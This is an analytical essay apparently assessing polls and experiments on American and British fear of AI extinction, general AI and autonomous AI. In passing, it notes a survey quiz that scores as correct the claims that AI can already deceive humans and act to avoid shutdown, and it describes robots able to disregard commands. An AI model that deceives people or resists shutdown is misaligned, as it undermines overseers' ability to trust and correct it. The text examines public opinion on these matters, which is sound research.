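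By this rough estimate, about 4 of the 32 points between 41% and 73% come from asking about AI instead of technology, 7 from events since the spring, and 8 from the "not sure" option. The remaining 13 or so come from the softer verb and other differences, including how the pollsters found people. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers, while YouGov uses an opt-in panel. Some people may also find it awkward to tell a live interviewer that they don't care about human survival.

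These numbers are all imprecise. The estimate for news depends on a guess about moderates, and it would be too low if YouGov did its September interviews before most of the warnings. The parts also overlap, because news can move people from "not sure" to "concerned". Still, it is hard to find assumptions under which news explains most of the 32 points, and it would be wrong to report that fear nearly doubled in six months. A pollster could measure the effect of wording by giving each version to a random half of a single sample.

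### Agreement and priority

Even if Quinnipiac's 73% figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of how much people care. In 2023 many AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities put the statement to American adults, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, but few of them said they worried much about AI in their daily lives. It is easy to agree that something should be a "global priority" when you don't have to say what should be a lower one.

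The Argument's poll, from May and June 2026, made voters choose their two most important issues, and 6% included AI. In the same poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. According to The Argument, exactly 25% of voters thought this but didn't rank AI as an important issue. That leaves only about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or around 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but it is close to the 6% among all voters, so expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on what people wanted politicians to work on.

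This is odd if we take the belief at face value. Perhaps the respondents think extinction is far off or unstoppable, or mean something weaker by "likely". Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast. Jain compares it with abortion in the United States, where polls had not shown how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The 6% may be out of date, because the poll predates the September warnings.

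Extinction also ranks last when people rate it alongside other harms. In the spring survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were about 15 other possible results of AI, and showed each person a random 10.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading fake video and audio | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
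| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Bias was the least worrying of the 15, and concern about extinction was 20 points lower still. Answers to "How concerned are you?" depend on both how terrible an outcome would be and how likely it seems. Most people have already seen a fake video, so they could be more concerned about fake videos than about extinction without considering them worse.

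In 2026, 64% of Americans told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, Quinnipiac University (2026) found 70% on a similar question, and Gallup found 79% when it asked about the next ten years. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that it has found worry about job losses throughout its research on AI, including among teenagers.

In a 2025 message test with 1,063 people, warnings about extinction were the least persuasive. In 2026, Engagious's argument for worrying about catastrophic risks was also unpersuasive, but its respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about those risks.

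This helps explain why far more people support regulation than fear extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A person worried only about fake videos or jobs could support any of these policies, so the 86% figure does not measure how many people fear for humanity.

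Some critics of the extinction warnings worry that dramatic stories about the end of the world will distract people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with about 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout the experiments, people were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

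The experiments are good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't have to make people less worried about bias. They are weaker evidence about politics, because legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Extinction could take attention away from other subjects there even if no individual reader becomes less worried about them.

### Do people invent their answers?

A more basic objection to all these figures is that most people have probably never considered whether AI will end the human race. When a pollster asks them, they may make up an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, which the pollster then reports as an opinion.

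In two YouGov polls, many people seem to have found whichever prediction about AI they were reading fairly plausible. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 US adults for Yahoo, and 61% said it was likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). About five months later, YouGov asked how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. This time, 54% said that this was likely or had already happened, and only 27% thought it unlikely. Opinion may have shifted a little between the polls, but surely not that far.

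Firm views about extinction also seem to be rarer than firm views about AI in general. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% were unsure whether they were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 8% who were unsure whether AI's effects on society would be good or bad. Careless clicking could add to the extreme answers. If about 8% of the Politico poll's respondents were habitual yes-sayers, as in Pew's opt-in samples, and all of them picked "almost certain", they would make up nearly half of the 17% who gave that answer.

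The usual argument that people don't answer polls about AI at random is that the polls agree with each other. Roser compares five American surveys from 2026, each with a random sample and its own wording, and in every one more people are negative about AI than positive. Random answers would not make all five polls lean the same way. This is a strong argument about general attitudes but a weaker one about extinction, because the five questions are about AI's overall effects, and answers on extinction vary far more with the wording.

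Answers to YouGov's extinction question have been fairly stable when the wording stayed the same. In the first 2023 poll, the question came after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics complained about parts of the survey. YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people with several changes and got much the same result, so the earlier questions probably didn't cause the concern. But stability alone can't rule out that people made up their answers, because a large group doing so would probably produce similar totals each time.

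Between 2023 and 2026, concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives. Both groups read the same question, so if people were reacting only to the wording, both should have changed about equally. At the very least, something new from outside the survey influenced liberals' answers, even if it was only a general impression from the news.

People who know more about AI seem to be at least as concerned as the public overall. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 36% of all adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. People often overrate their knowledge, and some in this group may have learned about AI from the warnings themselves. Work experience is a less subjective measure. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology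 industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, almost the same as the 41% in the whole sample.

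## Whether people fear general AI more than narrow AI

Few pollsters have asked the same question about both general and narrow AI, so there is little direct evidence on whether people fear general AI more. In the surveys that come closest, people are less favourable towards AI described as more capable and more general, often by around 10 percentage points. However, the descriptions also differ in other ways, and no survey seems to have varied generality alone.

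### Ordinary AI and "high-level machine intelligence"

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether they supported or opposed developing two kinds of AI. For ordinary AI, they gave respondents a short definition and five applications picked at random from a list of 14, such as translation and disease diagnosis (*General attitudes toward AI*). The other kind was machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person (*High-level machine intelligence*).

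| | AI | High-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 41% | 31% |
| Neither | 28% | 29% |
| Oppose | 22% | 27% |
| Don't know | 10% | 12% |

On a five-point scale, the average answer was 0.24 points lower for high-level machine intelligence than for AI, with a margin of error of 0.04. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is small, the same as if about one person in four had answered one step lower. The two answers had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match, so people's views of the more general technology were largely an extension of their views of AI.

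Low support doesn't necessarily mean fear, so Zhang and Dafoe also asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. 34% expected it to be harmful, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Just over a quarter expected it to be good. Their question about the dangers of ordinary AI was too different for a comparison, since it covered only the next ten years. In that question, people rated harm from AI as less likely and less severe than most of the other global risks listed.

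Opinion of ordinary AI has changed since then. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, manuscript updated June 2026) reports a survey that has asked 11 new Americans every day whether they support further development of AI. On a scale from -3 to +3, the average was 0.99 in the first month, in spring 2024, and 0.46 in May 2026. Support seems to have risen until about April 2025 and then fallen. Nobody appears to have repeated the question about high-level machine intelligence alongside this one, so we don't know whether the 2018 gap has grown or shrunk.

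### Less intelligent, as intelligent, more intelligent

YouGov made the clearest comparison in December 2023, when it asked 2,082 British adults how comfortable they were with AI at three levels of intelligence. For AI less intelligent than the average person, 47% were comfortable and 38% were not. For human-level AI, 37% were comfortable and 50% were not. For AI more intelligent than the average person, 26% were comfortable and 60% were not.

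Comfort fell by 10 points at the first step and 11 at the second. People seem to have become gradually less comfortable as the AI became more intelligent. If they saw human-level AI as a threshold, we might expect one of the drops to be much larger than the other.

These questions have little of the extra description that complicates the American surveys, but they measure reactions to an AI's intelligence rather than to the range of tasks it can do. YouGov conflates the two when it puts ChatGPT in the "less intelligent" group on the grounds that its makers designed it for a narrow range of tasks. A respondent could reasonably have put a chess program, which is far better than the average person at one game, in any of the three groups.

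Discomfort may also have more to do with work than with physical danger. In the same poll, 57% of Britons said human-level AI would be bad for workers, while half thought it would be good for businesses. Zhang and Dafoe's American definition refers to "economically relevant" tasks, which could easily make people think about their jobs.

### Expert-level and superhuman AI

The most detailed recent survey comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. In September and October 2025, its pollster, Bryson Gillette, described "Expert-level AI" to 2,000 American adults and asked them to rate its possible benefits and risks. The respondents then read about "Superhuman AI" and rated a second list. The survey also asked how companies should develop each kind, if at all. The table combines the full results with the breakdown in the institute's *The U.S. Public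 Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

| How to develop it | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once proven safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute calls the people in the first two rows "not bought in". They make up 56% for Expert-level AI (57% in some places, presumably because of rounding) and 64% for Superhuman AI, a difference of 7 or 8 points. The share who would never allow development rises more, by 13 points. Support for going ahead under current conditions hardly changes, so the net movement comes from people who set conditions or have no clear position.

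Over half of the 64% of Americans counted as opposing superhuman AI would accept it once somebody had shown it to be safe, so it would be misleading to report that all of them oppose it altogether. Many people would presumably set the same condition for a new drug or aircraft. The institute didn't ask the same question about a narrow system, such as a program that reads X-rays, so there is no baseline for comparison. In CBS News's September 2026 poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development even though the question was about AI as a whole. Some of the caution in the institute's figures must therefore apply to AI of any kind.

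People's ratings of the benefits and risks suggest that they support Superhuman AI less than Expert-level AI mostly because its benefits appeal to them less. On average, 68% considered a listed benefit a good reason to develop Expert-level AI, compared with 60% for Superhuman AI. The share who considered a listed risk a good reason not to develop the AI rose only from 62% for Expert-level AI to 64% or 65% for Superhuman AI.

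Even this comparison is rough, because the lists of benefits differ. "Curing diseases" appealed to 83% as a reason to develop Expert-level AI, while "ending disease, aging, and death" appealed to 58% as a reason to develop Superhuman AI. Some people want cures for diseases but don't want to live forever. Competing with other countries, which is on both lists, appealed to 60% as a reason to develop Expert-level AI and 59% as a reason to develop Superhuman AI.

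The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Everyone read about Expert-level AI first, and people who had just demanded proof of safety for that system may have felt they should answer more strongly about a more powerful one. The pollster could have checked this by giving a random half of the sample the descriptions in the opposite order.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a newer poll in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This is consistent with the earlier evidence but adds little about whether people fear general AI more than narrow AI.

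### AGI and support for bans

Other surveys have asked about AGI by name, with less alarming results. Jones and Steven Skiena ran two surveys of nearly 500 Americans each, in March 2021 and April 2023. *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024) describes the AGI in their surveys as a computer system able to do any intellectual task a human can. In *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), Jones and Skiena asked whether people thought such a system was possible, whether anyone should build it, and whether it should have the same rights as a human.

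Between the two surveys, Americans became more convinced that AGI was possible and more opposed to giving it human rights. They weakly favoured building it both times, with no statistically significant change, even though ChatGPT came out in between. Jones and Skiena planned another round for spring 2024, but no results from it seem to have appeared.

In separate weekly surveys from 2020 to 2022, Jones had asked Americans about developing AI rather than AGI. In April 2022 the average was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, also just on the favourable side. These surveys show no sign of a large gap between attitudes to AI and AGI, although a small one could easily go unnoticed in samples of 500.

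The second AGI sample came from Prolific, which may make the result too favourable to AGI. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same questionnaire to a Prolific sample and to a sample from other panels that matched the American population more closely. The Prolific group saw less risk in AI, and 57% of them wanted to ban the development of sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other group. Jones and Skiena used Google Surveys in 2021 and Prolific in 2023, so the switch could have hidden a real fall in support for AGI.

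The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has asked Americans about banning several kinds of advanced AI. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 7 with statements such as "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The average rating was 4.66 for that statement and 4.82 for the one about sentience.

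Surprisingly, the two bans were almost equally popular. People were at least as willing to ban a sentient machine, which could be narrow and not very clever, as a machine that is general and smarter than they are. Support for the bans also correlated at 0.64 with support for slowing AI development as a whole. Many of these people probably want less of any advanced AI they hear about.

A tendency to agree with any statement is unlikely to explain the majority for the AGI ban. The survey included both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support". If everyone had answered the two consistently, their averages would add up to 8. The actual total was 8.3, so the tendency to agree raised each average by perhaps 0.15 points. Subtracting that from the average for the AGI ban still leaves about 4.5, above the midpoint of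 4.

The choice of question affects support for a ban much more. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), only 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. AIMS found more than twice as much support for banning sentient AI, a nearly identical target. Having an alternative to a ban may explain part of the gap, since respondents in the 2025 study could also support softer measures, and 66% agreed with immediate regulation. It can't explain all of it, because AIMS also offered an alternative, slower development. Still, the 63% support for banning smarter-than-human AI could well have been much lower in another questionnaire.

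In later results for the sentience question, support was 66% at the end of 2024. There seems to be no newer figure for the ban on smarter-than-human AI.

### What the definitions say

Set side by side, the printed definitions show how little these surveys can say about generality by itself.

| Survey and term | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, AI | Tasks that usually need human intelligence | Not stated; five examples | Acts "without explicit human instructions" |
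| Zhang and Dafoe, high-level machine intelligence | Better than the median human | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute, Expert-level AI | As good as skilled experts | A wide range of tasks | "Autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals" |
| Future of Life Institute, Superhuman AI | Far beyond the best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Not stated, but can improve itself |
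| Jones and Skiena, AGI | Can do what a human can | Any intellectual task | Not stated |
| Bullock and colleagues, AGI | Smarter than humans | Only the word "general" | Not stated |
| YouGov, three levels of AI | Below, at or above average human intelligence | Not stated | Not stated |

In both American comparisons, the more general AI is also more capable. Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents about programs that classify images or translate, and then about machines that beat the median person at nearly all paid work. Support fell by 10 points, but part of that fall may be a reaction to capability rather than generality. Some respondents might also have objected to a machine that reads scans better than every radiologist but can do nothing else.

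In each survey, only the definition of the less general system mentions acting alone, so this difference in wording would not make generality look more frightening than it is. The institute's text on Expert-level AI uses five expressions for acting alone, including "without human guidance" and "on their own". The text on Superhuman AI uses none, though it describes a system that improves its own capabilities, which suggests little supervision.

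The printed wording on autonomy therefore can't explain why people were more negative about the second system. If anything, it may have narrowed the gap by making some people more negative about the first. But respondents may have assumed the second system was autonomous too, because they had read the word in the first description or because they thought a machine able to outmanoeuvre human organisations would act without permission.

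Comparing different surveys is riskier. In 2018, 22% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents opposed developing AI, and in 2025, 56% of the institute's respondents did not support Expert-level AI. The 34-point difference can't be attributed to generality alone, because the institute's system was also explicitly autonomous and as good as an expert. The surveys were also seven years apart, and the institute offered "only once proven safe" as an answer where Zhang and Dafoe offered "neither support nor oppose". Experiments that vary only autonomy, as the Corion study did, are better evidence of how much autonomy matters.

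The rest of each description also changes. The institute told people that critics warn of "significant risks" from Expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from Superhuman AI, and that Superhuman AI might follow Expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Zhang and Dafoe's everyday applications probably had the opposite effect, by making ordinary AI sound useful.

Polls show that Americans and Britons are less favourable to AI when it is both more capable and more general. Three pollsters found this with different wording, and respondents did not favour the stronger system in any of the comparisons. There is much weaker evidence that people fear generality itself.

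A proper test would hold the other two properties fixed. A random half of the sample could read about an AI that diagnoses illness as well as a specialist doctor and does nothing else. The other half could read about an AI that is equally good at diagnosis, law, engineering and running a company. In both versions, a person would approve every action. Any difference in the answers would then come from the wider range of tasks, although some readers would probably still imagine that the second AI had more power.

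### Whether knowledge makes people more worried

The institute also tested people's knowledge of AI by asking when it would be able to do each of 16 things, if it couldn't already. The high scorers, a quarter of the sample, got at least 12 right, while the low scorers, 15% of the sample, got seven or fewer. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65% of moderate scorers and 48% of low scorers.

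The institute thinks this is because people who understand AI recognise its dangers more readily. That may be true, but the quiz makes the result partly circular. Two of the answers scored as correct are that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to avoid shutdown. Fewer than half of respondents got the first right, and even fewer got the second. Even if both answers are correct, a person who already finds AI sinister is more likely to choose them. These two questions could easily lift someone from 10 or 11 correct answers into the top group. The institute could check this by rescoring the quiz without them.

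Careless answers are another possible cause, since people who click at random will do badly on any quiz. Low scorers were less impressed than high scorers by both the benefits and the risks of superhuman AI, which is what careless clicking would produce. For the average benefit, 62% of high scorers and 54% of low scorers saw a good reason to develop it. People clicking at random would choose one of the two "good reason" answers about a third of the time, because there were six options. If random clicking were the only difference between the groups, about 28% of low scorers would have to be doing it to explain the gap on benefits. That much random clicking would lower the average for risks from about 75% among high scorers to 63% among low scorers. The actual figure was 50%, so careless answers might explain half of the gap on risks.

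Some of the other half may come from an awkward question, which asked whether extinction was a good or bad reason *not* to develop the technology. About a fifth to a quarter of the whole sample called each risk of superhuman AI a bad reason, and some of them may have meant only that the outcome was bad. Careful readers would make that mistake less often and would also do better on the quiz. However, the question about how to develop superhuman AI did not have this ambiguity, and 72% of high scorers were still not bought in, compared with 49% of low scorers.

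High scorers were also older and more likely to be white and to have a degree. These differences seem too weak to explain a gap this large. In the AIMS data, education did not predict support for bans, and older people supported them only slightly more.

The link with knowledge reverses when people rate their own knowledge. In the institute's survey, 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI or machine learning and 39% of daily users. Support among people with low quiz scores was also 39%. People who work with AI may know things the quiz doesn't test, or they may have more to gain from it. Many self-described experts may also overrate their knowledge. The survey can't separate these explanations, and with 2,000 respondents, the group of AI workers was probably small.

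Knowledge may make more difference to how sharply people distinguish between kinds of AI. The institute reports that 71% of high scorers were "not bought in" to Expert-level AI, nearly the same as the 72% for Superhuman AI, but the 71% is almost certainly a misprint. The column adds up to 109%, and the overall figure of 57% is only possible if the share among high scorers was about 61% or 62%. If it was 61%, opposition rises from Expert-level to Superhuman AI by 11 points among high scorers, 6 among moderate scorers and 4 among low scorers.

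Zhang and Dafoe found something similar in 2018. Americans with a four-year degree were more supportive of AI than those without one, but among people who supported AI equally, those with a degree were more opposed to high-level machine intelligence. Less educated people may have answered both questions from their general feeling about AI, while graduates may have paid more attention to how high-level machine intelligence was defined.

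## Whether describing an AI as autonomous makes it seem more dangerous

Researchers have run proper randomised experiments on autonomy, but not on generality. People who learn about an autonomous machine see more danger in AI or robots than people who learn about one that waits for orders. But in the best-documented experiments the difference is small, and the autonomous machines do more than act unsupervised.

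### What autonomy means to lay people

Pauketat and colleagues ran three pilot studies with 374 American adults to develop their descriptions of Corion, the fictional assistant. In the first, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that go with each word. Their core set for autonomy included self-control and the ability to make one's own choices, along with the free will, independence and changeable goals mentioned earlier. The third study tested the draft descriptions on another 150 people.

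Roboticists usually mean something much narrower by "autonomy". Kim, Anthis and Sebo note in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* that their field rarely goes beyond a single measure, the degree to which a robot operates without human intervention. A robot vacuum does well on that measure, but most of the lay list better describes a person becoming independent.

People also linked free will with sentience. They connect the two ideas even when asked about each separately, so researchers testing the effect of autonomy have to check that participants aren't reacting to the idea of a machine with feelings.

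### Four experiments on Corion

Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In the first experiment, each version of its description had seven statements and a short example in which a breeze cools the room. The breeze prompts the autonomous Corion to start reading about wind, while the other stays off until someone needs a calculation.

Both groups then read the same account of Corion's working day, which ends with the boss blaming Corion for a mistake and making it work overtime while its colleagues stop. The account alone therefore can't create a difference between the groups. But people might worry more about a grievance in a machine that is free to act on it, or they might feel sorry for Corion.

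Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements measuring perceived harm, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". Three more statements measured support for bans on advanced AI.

The second experiment varied sentience instead. Some people read that Corion had no senses, moods or emotions. Others read that it had unlimited senses and a wide range of moods, and felt intense pleasure at the breeze. The third and fourth experiments varied both properties, so people read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The texts in the first three experiments labelled the properties, but the researchers removed the labels from the fourth in case they clashed with readers' own ideas of what the words meant.

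The table gives effects as Cohen's d. The autonomy and harm figures for the last two experiments are calculated from the published test statistics, as shown below.

| Experiment | People | What varied | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of autonomy on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | 0.28 | Not tested | None detected |
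| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Not tested | 0.32 | Not tested |
| 3 | 741 | Both | 0.24 | None detected | None detected |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both | 0.11 | None detected | None detected |

Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm in three separate samples. If the description had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 2.5%, 0.1% and 4.3% of the time. The third result would not be very convincing alone, but the researchers registered the prediction before collecting the data and all three samples supported it, so the effect is probably real.

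The paper's figure of 114 people failing the attention check in one Experiment 4 group, which read about the Corion with neither property, is almost certainly a misprint for 14, because the totals only add up with 14. Between 9 and 22 people failed in each of the other groups, so excluding 114 from this one could have produced a difference by itself.

Sentience had no consistent effect on perceived harm. In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm, perhaps because readers assumed that a sentient Corion would also be autonomous. The sentience text raised Corion's perceived autonomy by 37 points out of 100. In the first experiment, a 63-point rise in perceived autonomy accompanied a 0.48-point rise in perceived harm. At that rate, 37 points would correspond to a rise of about 0.28, roughly half of the 0.53-point rise in the second experiment. The other half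 could easily be due to chance. When participants in the third and fourth experiments were told whether the sentient Corion was autonomous, the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared, as this explanation would predict.

### How small the effect is

Cohen's d is easier to picture when converted to the chance that a random reader of the autonomous text reports more harm than a random reader of the other text. If answers follow a bell curve, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The formula divides by √2 because the difference between two people's answers varies √2 times as much as one person's answer.

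For the third and fourth experiments, Pauketat and colleagues report the statistic F instead of d. When a test compares two groups, d = √F × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes.

- Experiment 1: d = 0.28, and 0.28/√2 = 0.198, which gives a chance of 58%.
- Experiment 3: F = 10.44 with groups of 373 and 368, so d = 3.23 × 0.0735 = 0.24. This gives 57%.
- Experiment 4: F = 4.10 with groups of 726 and 725, so d = 2.02 × 0.0525 = 0.11. This gives 53%.

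The chance would be 50% if there were no effect. Averaging the three experiments, with more weight on the larger ones, gives a d of about 0.16 and a chance of about 55%, with a 95% interval from roughly 52% to 57%. If answers were as spread out as in the first experiment, a d of 0.16 would be a little under 0.3 points on the seven-point scale.

In the paper's meta-analysis of all four experiments, autonomy had an average effect of 0.70 across seven outcomes, including how autonomous and how sentient Corion seemed. This average would be easy to misquote as the effect on perceived harm, which is less than a quarter as large.

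The effect was smallest in Experiment 4, which had no labels. Perhaps the word "autonomous" is itself a little frightening, and readers react to it as well as to the facts about Corion. This would matter a lot for pollsters, who often use the word without giving any facts. It is only a guess, because nobody randomly assigned people to see labels or not, and the drop from 0.24 to 0.11 could be due to chance. The participants also differed, with 12% working with AI in the first experiment and 24% in the fourth.

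### Why support for bans did not rise

Describing Corion as autonomous had no detectable effect on support for bans in any of the experiments. In the fourth, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero, with a margin of about ±0.1 in units of d.

I would not read much into this, because the effect on perceived harm was too small to have changed support for bans much. Perceived harm and support for bans were correlated at 0.45 to 0.58. If autonomy raises perceived harm by 0.16 and about half of that carries over to bans, support would rise by 0.08, which would probably be too small to detect even with 1,451 participants.

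The bans also matched the description poorly. One was on AI-enhanced humans and another on developing sentience in AI. A reader made uneasy by an assistant that switches itself on has little reason to want a ban on enhanced humans.

Sympathy may also have played a part. Readers of the autonomous text agreed more with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". This effect had a d of 0.44 in the first experiment, compared with 0.28 for harm, and in the fourth it was more than twice the effect on harm. Readers seem to have seen the autonomous Corion as more like a person, which could make them both warier of it and kinder to it.

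### Robots that can disregard commands

An earlier experiment did find that describing robots as autonomous made people more opposed to robotics research. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed participants in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. One group was told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other was told that they could only follow commands.

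People in the first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to human jobs, resources and safety ("realistic threats") and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also viewed robots more negatively and were more opposed to robotics research.

Złotowski and colleagues report that both kinds of threat "mediated" the opposition to research, and that realistic threats were often the stronger of the two. This means that differences in how threatened people felt could statistically account for at least some of the difference in opposition. We would expect this if the video made people worry about jobs and safety and that worry turned them against research. But the experiment randomised only the video, not how threatened people felt. People who came to dislike robots for some other reason might also have agreed more readily that robots are a threat.

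Several differences likely explain why this study found an effect on policy and the Corion experiments did not. The most obvious is that a robot able to disregard commands is more alarming than an assistant that takes up reading. The phrase "capable of disregarding human commands" describes a loss of control, and viewers could also see that the robot had a body.

The earlier research also matched its descriptions more closely to its questions. As Stapels and Eyssel (2021) point out in *Robocalypse?*, it presented robots in general as more or less autonomous. Viewers who had just heard that robots can ignore people were then asked what they thought of robots, whereas readers of the Corion text had to generalize from one unusual assistant to all AI.

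Finally, opposing research is milder than supporting a ban. Pauketat and colleagues describe the 2017 result as support for "halting" robotics research, while the study's own summary refers only to "more opposition". Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), an overlapping team, measured support for robotics research in a related experiment, *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*. They told participants about the US government's National Robotics Initiative, then asked how much they supported it and how much they supported spending taxpayers' money on robotics research. If the 2017 questions were similar, some of the opposition may have come from people who didn't want to pay for the research.

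### Setting one's own goals and acting unsupervised

The autonomous Corion chooses a new goal, so the experiments tested reactions to more than an AI acting without supervision. They don't directly show how people would judge a coding agent that works all night on the task it was given.

Stapels and Eyssel came closer to the plain meaning of "autonomous". They had 163 German students read about VIVA, a home robot then still in development. In one description, VIVA moves around the flat and goes to its charger on command. In the other, it moves and recharges on its own, and it suggests music when its owner comes home tired, though the owner still decides whether to play any.

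Students felt more torn about the autonomous VIVA, but their positive and negative evaluations of it did not conflict more. The difference in how torn they felt was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for students' experience and comfort with technology. The drawbacks students listed included loss of privacy and social isolation. The study examined mixed feelings more than danger, so it doesn't show how threatening people find autonomy on its own. It does suggest that people see both attractions and drawbacks in a robot that acts unprompted on small household matters.

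The experiment in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* compares an autonomous robot with one that a person operates from the next room. The four studies make rather different comparisons.

| Study | Non-autonomous version | Autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues | Cannot turn itself on | Turns itself on and changes its goals |
| Złotowski and colleagues | Can only follow commands | Can disregard commands |
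| Stapels and Eyssel | Acts on command | Acts and makes suggestions unprompted |
| *Anthropomorphism of Robots* | A person controls it remotely | Acts by itself using AI |

A better test of supervision would keep the AI's goal the same. Every participant could read about an AI that a company has told to cut its electricity bill. In one version a manager approves each change to the heating and machinery, and in the other the AI makes the changes and the manager sees only the monthly bill. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this on how dangerous people think AI is. The closest evidence is about what people prefer in particular uses. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), for example, found that Americans often want an AI agent to do much of the work while a person stays partly involved or has the final say.

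Such a test could find a larger or smaller effect than the Corion experiments did. Corion probably seemed more threatening than an unsupervised tool would because it had goals of its own. But Corion used its freedom for something harmless, and an AI that controlled a factory's machinery might worry people more even if it had no goals of its own.

The measured effect is also smaller because the harm questions are about "Robots/AIs", not Corion. If a reader came to see Corion as rather sinister but AI as a whole as no worse than before, the perceived harm score would not change. So the 55% is an estimate of how much one description changes people's view of AI in general. The autonomous Corion may well have seemed a good deal more dangerous than the other one, but the harm questions did not measure this.

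All four Corion samples were American volunteers from Prolific who, on average, called themselves somewhat liberal. This matters little when comparing two randomly assigned groups, unless autonomy frightens other Americans much more or much less, which none of the experiments can rule out.

### Autonomy and generality together

No published experiment seems to have varied both autonomy and generality and asked about danger, so we don't know whether people mind an unsupervised AI more when it can do many kinds of tasks. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that future research study how autonomy interacts with other capacities, such as language and intelligence.

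Some experiments have varied an AI's autonomy without measuring how dangerous people think it is. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), for example, varied how independent an AI is from human control, along with several other features such as whether it has a body, and measured how much moral consideration people give it. Autonomy can raise moral consideration and fear at the same time, so these results don't show whether autonomy makes an AI seem more dangerous.

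The 2016 study by Yogeeswaran and colleagues is the most useful on capability. Its 311 American participants watched a video that included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, a robot built to look just like its engineer, or NAO, a humanoid but clearly mechanical robot. Half heard that the new robots could outperform people at tasks such as weightlifting, tennis and chess. The others heard only that the robots could do these things.

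Superior ability made no overall difference to how threatening robots seemed, but for the lifelike Geminoid it raised the perceived threat to jobs, resources and safety from 4.33 to 4.88 on a seven-point scale. For the more mechanical-looking NAO, the rating fell from 4.49 to 4.25, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that people may assume a capable but obviously mechanical robot is under human control. If they are right, people's assumptions about autonomy affect how much capability frightens them. However, the study didn't measure those assumptions, and a robot that plays both tennis and chess is only slightly more general than one that plays tennis.

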